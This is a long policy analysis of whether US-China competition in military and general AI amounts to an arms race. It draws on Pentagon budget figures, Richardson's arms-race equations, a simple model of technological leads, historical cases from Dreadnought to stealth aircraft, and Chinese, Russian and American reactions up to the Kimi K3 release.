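Pete Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins", according to Lawfare. "Race" here could mean an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons or forces in reaction to each other, or a technology race, in which they compete to develop or adopt a technology first. A technology race doesn't have to involve weapons, so a country can lose one to a rival that has built no additional weapons.

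In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Scharre (2021) argued that there was no AI arms race under a definition Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace required two or more states of roughly comparable strength to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 25. Scharre thought the United States and China met the conditions on rivalry and strength but not the one on spending growth. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget.

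The Pentagon now wants to spend far more. In April 2026 it requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in the 2027 financial year, about 7 percent of a total request of $1.45 trillion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). More than half of the $102.5 billion is for drones and defences against them. The items labelled as AI come to $48.9 billion, of which $46 billion would pay for computing infrastructure. That alone is 3.4 percent of the total request, about five times the share that Scharre cited, though the categories don't match exactly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of the office in charge of autonomous warfare would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year.

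However, the whole $102.5 billion requested depends on a separate bill outside the annual budget, and Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June senior senators doubted Congress would pass one. The Senate's own bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, would give the autonomous warfare office an extra $3 billion. The request looks like the spending of a country in an arms race, but the Senate's figure for that office is much more modest. Neither figure settles whether there is an arms race under Wallace's definition, which also requires abnormal growth in China and proof that each side's spending is a response to the other's.

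Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon. He compared it to electricity and expected it to affect national power mainly through the economy. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent. If AI has effects on a similar scale, military budgets will be a poor measure of which country is ahead.

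Scharre thinks the competition can do harm. Even without unusual spending, rivals may hand more and more decisions to machines to keep up with each other's speed, until each has less control over its forces and neither is ahead. He gives an older example of two sides harming themselves this way. Germany took up poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it, and gas then added to the suffering of both armies without giving either much advantage.

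Most scholars share his view of the term. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that they tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, although that competition may include an arms race in military uses of AI. Kot accepts that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race in the strict sense, but defends the phrase as a metaphor for any destabilising competition driven by mutual fear. Some critics object that scientists and companies develop AI across borders, so picturing two national teams makes little sense. Kot replies that governments increasingly control those cross-border flows. Others object that AI is many technologies, and Kot answers that both governments now care most about general-purpose models.

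These are reasonable replies, but the wider sense makes fear part of the definition, and anyone making the self-defeat argument has to prove that fear drives the competition. The term "technology race" does not assume that it does.

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to create one, because the label shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy. This would be an example of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because governments that already feel threatened are also the most likely to talk about an arms race.

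### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, tried to describe arms races mathematically. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two rival states. In his model they change as follows:

- rate of change of *x* = *ay* − *mx* + *r*
- rate of change of *y* = *bx* − *ny* + *s*

The terms *ay* and *bx* represent fear, since each state arms faster when its rival has more weapons. The terms *mx* and *ny* represent cost, which slows a state's buildup more as its own forces grow. The constants *r* and *s* represent grievances or ambitions that would lead each state to arm even if the other had no weapons.

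The build-up levels off if *mn* is greater than *ab*, meaning that cost restrains the two states more than fear drives them. Suppose that each year, each state adds armaments equal to 20 percent of its rival's stock, cuts 40 percent of its own because of the cost, and adds 10 units out of ambition. Both then settle at 50 units. If greater fear raises the reaction to the rival from 20 to 30 percent, they settle at 100 units. If it raises the reaction to 50 percent, the build-up never levels off.

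Richardson fitted his equations to the military spending of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913, and found that the yearly increase rose almost in a straight line with their total spending. But he had only four yearly increases, and a good fit does not show that fear was the cause. By the late 1960s, some American analysts worried that the idea of action and reaction had led their government into bad decisions about nuclear weapons, as an article in War on the Rocks recounts.

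Richardson's equations are also hard to apply to a technological lead, because they describe how much each side has, and both sides can double their efforts without changing who is ahead. Researchers also lack an agreed unit to put into the equations. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that so many statistics about AI exist that someone can support almost any story by selecting them carefully.

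### How a sprint can shorten a lead

A simpler model, original to this report and using invented numbers, deals with the lead directly. Suppose a test scores each country's best AI model. The leading country gains *g* points a month. The follower gains *h* points a month on its own, plus a share *k* of the gap between them, because copying is easier than discovering. The follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and study its products, and the further behind it is, the more there is for it to learn.

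Each month the gap therefore changes by *g* − *h* − *k* × gap. It stops changing when it reaches (*g* − *h*)/*k*. If *g* is 1.25, *h* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.1, the gap settles at 7.5 points. The leader gains 1.25 points a month, so the follower is six months behind.

Now the leader takes fright and speeds up to 1.75 points a month. The result depends on the follower.

| | Leader's speed (*g*) | Follower's own speed (*h*) | Gap in points | Lead in months |
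|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sprint | 1.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Sprint, no response | 1.75 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Sprint, strong response | 1.75 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Sprint, very strong response | 1.75 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

After the strong response, the gap is again 7.5 points, as it was at the start, but the lead has fallen from 6 months to 4.3. This is because the leader now takes less time to gain 7.5 points.

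The lead in months is the gap divided by *g*, or (1 − *h*/*g*)/*k*. For a given *k*, it depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, so it shrinks whenever the follower speeds up by a larger proportion than the leader does. The sprint raised the leader's speed by 40 percent, adding half a point a month. If the follower also speeds up by 40 percent, from 0.5 to 0.7, it adds only a fifth of a point, yet the lead stays at six months. Followers have this advantage because the same increase is a larger proportion of a lower speed.

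The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the follower speeds up to 0.85, the gap grows to 9 points while the lead falls to about five months, so officials could truthfully say the lead had grown and critics that it had shrunk. The lead in months matters more for judging how long only the leader will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, while the gap in points matters more if the two sides' systems will fight each other.

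The sprint's result would take time to judge. If the follower takes a year to react, the gap first widens to about 11 points, and the sprint looks like a success. If the follower then speeds up to 1.25, the gap is back to 7.5 points after about nine more months and still falling towards 5.

Whether a sprint backfires in this model depends on why *h* went up. If the follower was going to speed up to 1.0 whatever the leader did, the lead would have fallen to 2.5 points, or two months, without a sprint. The sprint kept it at 4.3 months, so acting on the fear prevented a larger loss. If instead the follower sped up only because of the sprint, the leader lost 1.7 months of its lead by sprinting. An observer would see the same fall from 6 months to 4.3 in both cases.

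The leader can also try to reduce *k*, such as through secrecy or export limits. With *k* at 0.1, no sprint can produce a lead of more than ten months, even if the follower makes no effort of its own. Halving *k* at the original speeds would give a lead of twelve months. But the same measures may provoke the follower to work harder on its own, which raises *h*.

A real follower might also respond to a sprint by giving up, which would lower *h* and make the sprint more effective than the table suggests. It might instead take more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a race in which either side can deploy a dangerous technology before it knows how to make it safe. They found that a weak follower holds back unless it catches up, but a fairly capable one will risk deploying the technology if the two sides are hostile enough. A leader that stays slightly ahead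 of a hostile rival may therefore face more reckless behavior from it.

### Three older leads

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, where most earlier battleships had four, and new turbine engines made it faster. It made Britain's older battleships obsolescent, as Hasik points out, but other navies were already planning similar ships. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea for such a ship in 1903, and by the spring of 1905 Congress had approved two and Japan had started one. Britain would have lost the benefit of its old fleet within a few years anyway.

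Britain gained time by building *Dreadnought* first. Germany had to redesign its ships, and laid down no new battleship between August 1905 and June 1907. It then sped up to four large warships a year, and Britain responded in 1909 by ordering eight. When war came in 1914, Britain had about three dreadnoughts for every two German ones, compared with a lead of about two to one in older battleships. Its proportional lead had shrunk, at great expense to both countries. *Dreadnought* was only partly the cause, since Germany had already passed the laws that created its battle fleet in 1898 and 1900.

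In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. American planners had feared that Soviet missile defences would stop single warheads, and wanted to overwhelm those defences with more. The 1972 treaty on missile defence largely removed that danger, but the deployment continued. Another agreement that year limited missile launchers but not warheads, which suited the United States because it was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles.

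The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the biggest, compared with three on the American Minuteman III. By the end of the decade, the Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the American deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

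This is the best of the three examples of a fear of loss causing the loss, but it is still open to doubt. Soviet commanders had their own reasons to want more warheads, and Harold Brown told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". If he was right, American restraint would have changed little. Both governments proposed limits in 1970, but the Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet version would have allowed testing to continue. So nobody found out whether Moscow would have accepted a verifiable ban.

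The American lead in stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect, lasted much longer. The F-117 entered service in 1983. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, followed in 2017, and Russia's a few years later. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published the basic theory in Moscow in 1962, and engineers at Lockheed used a translation to work out how an aircraft's shape would reflect radar. Rivals lacked the computing, materials and manufacturing skill to turn the theory into an aircraft. The United States also kept the F-117 secret until 1988, so for some years rivals had less to react to.

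The United States was also lucky that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the year the F-117 became famous over Iraq, and that Russia could afford little new development for a long time afterwards. Despite the US lead in stealth, rivals kept looking for ways to counter stealth aircraft. A Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 in 1999, and China built missiles that could hit the airfields such aircraft fly from.

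| | What a rival needed in order to follow | Time before a rival had its own |
|---|---|---|
| ***Dreadnought*** | Shipyards and gun factories, which Germany had | About 3 years |
| **Multiple warheads** | Large missiles, which the Soviet Union had, and more accurate guidance | About 5 years |
| **Stealth** | Materials, computing and manufacturing skill that rivals lacked | More than 30 years |

The rival's ability to act on its alarm explains the difference better than the alarm itself. Germany was alarmed by *Dreadnought*, and Marshal Ogarkov was alarmed by the American weapons of the early 1980s, yet Germany had its own dreadnoughts in three years and the Soviet Union never had a stealth aircraft in service. In the model's terms, a frightened follower can raise *h* quickly only if it has the right industry. The model also leaves out a danger seen in the multiple-warhead case, that a new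 technology may suit the follower better than the country that introduced it.

The US lead in AI resembles both the short leads and the long one. Much of the theory is public, and China has plenty of people who can use it, but the most advanced chips are about as hard to make as a stealth aircraft. The measured gap between the best US and Chinese models is a matter of months, so the lead has so far been much more like *Dreadnought*'s than the F-117's.

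## How China and Russia reacted to American advances

The self-defeat argument holds only if rivals feel threatened by American technology and act on that feeling. Scholars cannot read the Chinese government's secret papers, so for *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist then at Lancaster University, read what Chinese officers and defence engineers write for one another.

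### What Chinese military writers said

Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence includes the word for "intelligent". Zeng found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters, reviewed them all and used software to find which words appeared most often. Most of the authors worked for Chinese military institutes, universities or companies.

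The earliest article, from 1988, described American software that helped managers make decisions, and said China should have "some sense of urgency" about studying it. Chinese military writers then showed little interest in AI until 2015. After that, the number of articles grew fast but never exceeded about 25 a year. Zeng connects the growth with Hagel's announcement of the Third Offset in November 2014 and with the success of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the Chinese board game Go.

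AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Some foreign analysts called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo worked and how armed forces might use its methods to make decisions. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that AI was unlike earlier military technologies and, like Trump, thought that coming second would be worth almost nothing. Hu wrote that an army can buy the modern machines it lacks and can catch up gradually on computer networks. With AI, however, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave enough time.

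Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The writers mostly wanted to catch up with it. Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defence electronics company, described the Third Offset as an attempt to widen the American lead and wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up". Other writers called China's military AI slow and its use in training weak. While Americans were warning that China had already won the AI race, Zeng found Chinese writers who admired American AI and hoped to narrow the gap.

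Zeng concludes that American advances made China's strategists feel insecure and compelled China to react. The articles are good evidence of the insecurity but weaker evidence that it drove Chinese policy, partly because people who write about military AI tend to believe in the technology. Few of the 140 articles express any doubt, though in one Li Hao and Du Yanbo warn that AI might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese armed forces. Wang's employer also stood to gain from higher spending, and warning that a rival is pulling ahead helps win a bigger budget in any country. None of the writers spoke for the government, and the sample ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared.

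The word counts are also hard to interpret. The United States leads in AI and publishes a great deal about its plans, so military writers anywhere would mention it often. A similar count of French or Indian journals would show whether the Chinese ones are unusual. In the study's favour, neither search term refers to the United States, so Zeng did not pick articles for their interest in it. Still, 50 of the 140 articles never mention the country.

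Fear of the United States could explain the timing, but so could the worldwide boom in deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. By 2015, deep learning was exciting researchers in nearly every field. Zeng did not compare the growth with that of Chinese articles on AI in medicine or farming. If those articles multiplied in the same years, the technology probably explains much of the growth. The 1988 article is another reason for caution. Its author used American progress to argue for urgency even though China and the United States were then cooperating against the Soviet Union, and such arguments can come from admiration for the leading country as well as fear of it.

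A mistake in a 2020 article from the sample suggests that fear played some part. The article says that the US military released the "National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan" in 2016, but the White House published it, as a plan for federally funded research of all kinds. Kot's theory predicts this sort of confusion between civilian and military work. AlphaGo is a more striking example, because a London company had built it to play a board game and within months Chinese officers were studying it as a tool of command.

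### Trap, hoax or bid for superiority

Chinese analysts disagreed about the purpose of the Third Offset. Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the Chinese armed forces' Academy of Military Science, described the debate in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017), written for an American university series. According to Fan, hundreds of Chinese papers on the subject had appeared since 2014. Some analysts thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into a military competition that favoured the United States. Others called it a hoax to cover American weaknesses. Still others took it at face value, as an attempt to strengthen American superiority and protect American allies.

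The trap theory had some plausibility, since Andrew Marshall had recommended much the same strategy against the Soviet Union in 1972. The three readings also called for different responses. An analyst who suspected a trap would advise against matching the Americans, and one who suspected a hoax would see little need to act. Only those who believed in the programme had a clear reason to hurry. The self-defeat argument tends to rely on a rival reacting as a single actor driven by fear, but many of the people advising the rival in this case did not have that kind of fear.

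Fan believed the American bid for superiority was real and came from anxiety about relative economic decline, a more confident China and a more assertive Russia. But he doubted it would work as well as the earlier offset strategies. The American share of the world economy had fallen from about 34 percent during the Cold War to 23 percent, and budget cuts might leave the Pentagon short of money. China had also studied the Soviet Union's fate and would not "follow the track of the overturned cart".

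He therefore predicted that China would develop the technologies it needed most rather than compete tit for tat. He expected these to include aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare. All four also appear in his account of American strengths and priorities, so the response he forecast was less asymmetric than he suggested. His list did not include AI, which the Chinese government made a national priority six months later.

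Later evidence partly supports Fan. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University, covers requests for proposals, the public notices that the Chinese armed forces use to invite companies to bid for work. The researchers started with more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024 and examined a large subset by hand. They found many for technology to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. This is the asymmetric approach, since a country that uses AI to find an opponent's aircraft carriers can build fewer of its own.

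Other requests look more like imitation. The Chinese military wants software that combines data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets, as the American Maven Smart System does. One notice was for a way to control more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But China also has its own reasons for wanting such tools. Its leaders distrust their officers' judgment and, Probasco and colleagues think, hope AI will make up for it. Some notices had little to do with the United States, such as a request to score how risky people are based on the websites they had registered on.

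Most of the projects were small, often with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers had no access to classified contracts and could not tell which projects succeeded. They chose not to count requests by purpose, so the emphasis on countering American strengths is their judgment.

A larger problem with using these notices to support the self-defeat argument is that China would want to find American submarines even if the United States had no AI programme. Its requests show that it takes American military power seriously, but not that an American lead in AI made China try harder.

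### The 2017 plan

The Obama White House published two documents on AI in October 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the technology and made recommendations to the government, and an accompanying research plan set priorities for federal funding. According to Zeng, many Chinese strategists took the documents as a sign that the United States was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. Two months later, the American analysts Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania argued that China was using America's own plan.

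The Chinese plan does resemble the American documents. Both governments wanted long-term public funding for research, a larger skilled workforce, common technical standards, and work on safety and ethics. But the Chinese plan went further. It set deadlines for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and by 2030 become the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry of one trillion yuan. One of its six main tasks was to integrate military and civilian work on AI, including for command and defence equipment. The American documents set no date for world leadership and no target for the size of the industry.

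China took the American plan more seriously than the next American government did. Trump took office three months after its publication, and Brown found that his administration did little about AI policy until 2019. So in 2017 China was partly reacting to an American effort that had stalled.

Copying a plan is also poor evidence of fear, because governments borrow ideas from countries they admire. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, five months before the White House published its documents. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades. The American documents probably influenced the form of the 2017 plan and may have brought it forward, but China would likely have produced some kind of AI strategy anyway.

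Official talk of danger may also have had a domestic purpose. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The message worked partly because Chinese people already had historical anxieties about technological weakness. The government may have shared this fear while exploiting it, but its alarming statements, like those from Washington, may be aimed at an audience at home.

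In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng finds that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Chinese officials worry about falling behind and about ideas that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. They responded by regulating generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while also trying to improve China's own. Such regulation can slow companies down, so alarm at an American advance can lead the Chinese government to restrain its AI industry as well as promote it.

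### Whether China wants the same prize

Americans who talk of a race often assume that both countries are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Some people expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to follow soon afterwards. If China is pursuing something else, American progress towards AGI may provoke a weaker response than the self-defeat argument implies.

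Kyle Chan, a China specialist, argues in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning that they believe AI will transform the economy and want to use it everywhere, including in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but AGI is not their overriding goal. He expects China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles because it makes most of the parts and has the factories to put them to work. Those robots then produce data for training better ones. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer go further in *Embodied AI* (2025), saying Beijing believes that true dominance in AI will come from machines that act on their own in the physical world.

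Chinese policy largely fits this description. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, sees these figures more as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts than as real targets. In December 2026 Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported a government figure of more than 80 percent for key industries. This shows that the government wants to measure how widely AI is used, but it is weak evidence of how much work AI does, because a penetration rate can count a factory that uses AI for a single task.

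Chinese companies also aren't buying computing power as if they expected to reach AGI first. In a comparison by Brookings, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is an average of about $160 billion per American company, or about nine times Alibaba's yearly average.

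But this may reflect a shortage of advanced chips rather than China's preferences. American restrictions limit its supply, and Chan himself says they make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the American scale. That gives China good reason to concentrate on cheap, efficient models and on putting them to use, whatever its leaders think of AGI. Its behaviour with plentiful chips would be a much better guide to its aims.

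The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the best-developed argument on the other side, which is that China pursues AGI and wide adoption together, with each supporting the other. Some solid evidence supports this. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to general AI, and in 2023 the city adopted measures including "exploring new paths" towards AGI. Shanghai followed with a programme in 2025. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

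The evidence from the national government is thinner. The 2017 plan mentions theories of general AI as a subject for research. Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, in 2018 that scientists should venture into uncharted areas of AI, but he did not use the term AGI, as the Jamestown Foundation acknowledges. None of the passages the foundation quotes from the AI Plus plan mentions AGI either. The foundation also treats an instruction to develop "general large models and industry-specific large models" as support for its case. But "general" there seems to mean only that a model is useful in more than one industry, and officials could give that instruction without believing in AGI.

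Xi's public statements support both sides. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (July 2026), Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which mattered because people used them widely. *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he also called for openness and permanent human control, and urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far, probably a reference to American restrictions. But he was addressing foreign guests, and in April 2025 he had told the Politburo that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That sounds like a race, although the phrase doesn't specify what the winner would get.

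Chinese companies have since moved closer to the American view. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The post describes Chinese AI companies as convinced of AGI but not yet of superintelligence. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers take the warning as its own opinion rather than a change of policy. Still, the warning makes it harder to claim that Chinese officials never think about superintelligence.

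On balance, the Chinese government seems to want leadership in AI without making its strategy depend on AGI, while some of the country's leading companies are becoming more ambitious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that it may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing. American fears of a Chinese competitor would then be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, because the United States would have helped to create that competitor.

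David Edelman, who advised Obama on technology, suggested in the Brookings discussion how this might already have happened. American restrictions and hostile statements may have helped economic nationalists in Beijing win support for an enormously expensive effort to make China self-sufficient in chips. Xi already wanted this, but Edelman wondered whether he would otherwise have had the backing to pay for it, and said we may never know.

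### Russia

Vladimir Putin has described the stakes more dramatically than Xi. In September 2017 he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that nobody should have a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. In 2019 Russia adopted a national AI strategy running to 2030.

Russia's clearest response to American technology has been in nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that it could build missile defences. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past such defences, including Avangard, a manoeuvring glider launched by a missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. He said they were a response to the American withdrawal, though Soviet engineers had worked on similar gliders in the 1980s.

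Russia has had more difficulty with AI than China has. In 2017 some of the Chinese writers in Zeng's sample thought Russia was ahead of China in putting military AI to practical use. The following year Russia tested the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, in Syria. A Russian military researcher reported that its operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, and doubted that such vehicles would be ready for ordinary combat within ten years.

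Since 2022 the war in Ukraine has shaped Russian work on military AI far more than any American programme has. Russia has built large numbers of Lancet attack drones and has tried to enable its drones to follow a target after jamming cuts them off from their operators. Much of this work responds directly to Ukrainian drones. Russia still depends on foreign electronics, and Ukrainian investigators have found American-designed Nvidia processors in the wreckage of Lancets.

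Russia also has less money and fewer people than the United States. Fan put its economy at about an eighth the size of the American one, and the Russian digital minister said that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the total, left the country in 2022. Sanctions make advanced chips expensive and hard to obtain. Russia is therefore unlikely to take the lead in AI from the United States, however alarmed it becomes.

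A weaker rival can respond in more dangerous ways than trying to catch up. The Soviet Union built a system, often called "dead hand", that could help launch its nuclear missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues worry that states losing ground could again be drawn to automating nuclear decisions. If Russia could not match an American lead in AI and handed more of the decision to launch to machines, that lead might make the United States less safe.

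## How American policy reacted to Chinese advances

According to the self-defeat argument, China reacts to American technology, and Washington in turn sees Chinese progress as a threat and pushes harder. Washington's reaction is easier to study than China's because the US government publishes its export rules and its officials argue in public.

### From suspect buyers to a suspect country

Kot's thesis includes a history of American export controls on China since 1949. Kot uses process tracing to test whether the difficulty of telling China's civilian users of technology from its military ones shaped these controls, checking for its influence at each turning point in the policy.

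In the 1980s, Washington wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, and after 1984 it sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. The killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 ended the arms sales, and the Soviet collapse removed the shared enemy. American companies still wanted to sell computers and telecommunications equipment in China, and foreign competitors were ready to take their place. A group of officials known as the "Run Faster" coalition argued that blocking such sales would make the United States less safe, since the Pentagon increasingly depended on the companies that would lose the business.

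The United States compromised by supplying Chinese civilians and refusing the Chinese military. Rules introduced in 1996 let civilian buyers import computers rated at up to 7,000 on the US government's scale of computing speed without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. The system was still loose in 2020, when the United States sold China $22.6 billion worth of goods subject to export controls, 97.9 percent of them without a licence.

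By then American officials doubted that they could tell Chinese military buyers from civilian ones. Under Xi, China has pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces. Kot cites a study of 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020, in which private companies made up 60.8 percent of the known suppliers. Most were small, and two thirds were no more than about ten years old.

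The US government first responded by adding more Chinese companies to the Entity List. The list, which the Commerce Department has kept since 1997, identifies foreign organisations to which American firms may not freely sell controlled technology. The first Trump administration added the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, and the number of Chinese entries grew almost sixfold over the next six years.

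| Reason Washington gave for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diverting goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diverting goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |

By April 2025, China had 1,065 entries, nearly as many as Russia's 1,083, although only Russia was fighting a war. The United Arab Emirates came third with 185.

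Washington's main stated reason for listing Huawei was its dealings with Iran, but Kot thinks the administration also wanted leverage in trade talks. Some companies have also disputed the military label. The phone maker Xiaomi sued after the Pentagon put it on a separate list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon then removed it.

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped trying to separate military from civilian buyers of the most advanced technology. It required licences to export advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, even when they were ordinary commercial products.

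Kot concludes that the controls tightened as Chinese civilians and soldiers became harder to tell apart, though the thesis rests on this one case. Kot also discusses a simpler explanation, that hostility produces both the suspicion and the controls. The 1980s seem to support it, since Washington armed China even though its economy was still largely state-controlled. A proper test would compare two equally hostile periods, one in which Chinese civilians and soldiers were easier to tell apart than in the other, but such a pair may not exist.

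Neither explanation depends on Chinese progress in AI. When Washington imposed the October 2022 controls, a month before the release of ChatGPT, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Washington therefore took one of its most severe steps when its lead was probably close to its longest. This timing is consistent with fear of losing the lead later, but not with Washington simply reacting to Chinese advances.

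### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model to shock Washington, on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. It was also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware could run and adapt it. A week later Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most advanced models, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

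On the day of R1's release, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order because it had "hamstrung American AI companies". But Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision that Trump had already made.

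The United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China and then loosened them. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. Kot cites news reports suggesting that DeepSeek researchers' alleged ties to the Chinese military were part of the reason. Three months later the government agreed to let sales resume, and Rendall and colleagues note that it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

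DeepSeek's R1 model changed how officials talked more than it changed policy. It probably added urgency to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, but Trump and much of the industry had wanted lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres before DeepSeek drew attention in Washington.

### Kimi K3

The reaction in the summer of 2026 was more hostile. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16 (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall (Quartz, 2026). The company promised to publish the weights by July 27. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Alibaba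 also released a strong model that month, and Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

American commentators drew different lessons from Kimi K3. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected the first day's reactions. Sacks said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the researcher Gary Marcus questioned the $1 trillion that American companies were spending. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

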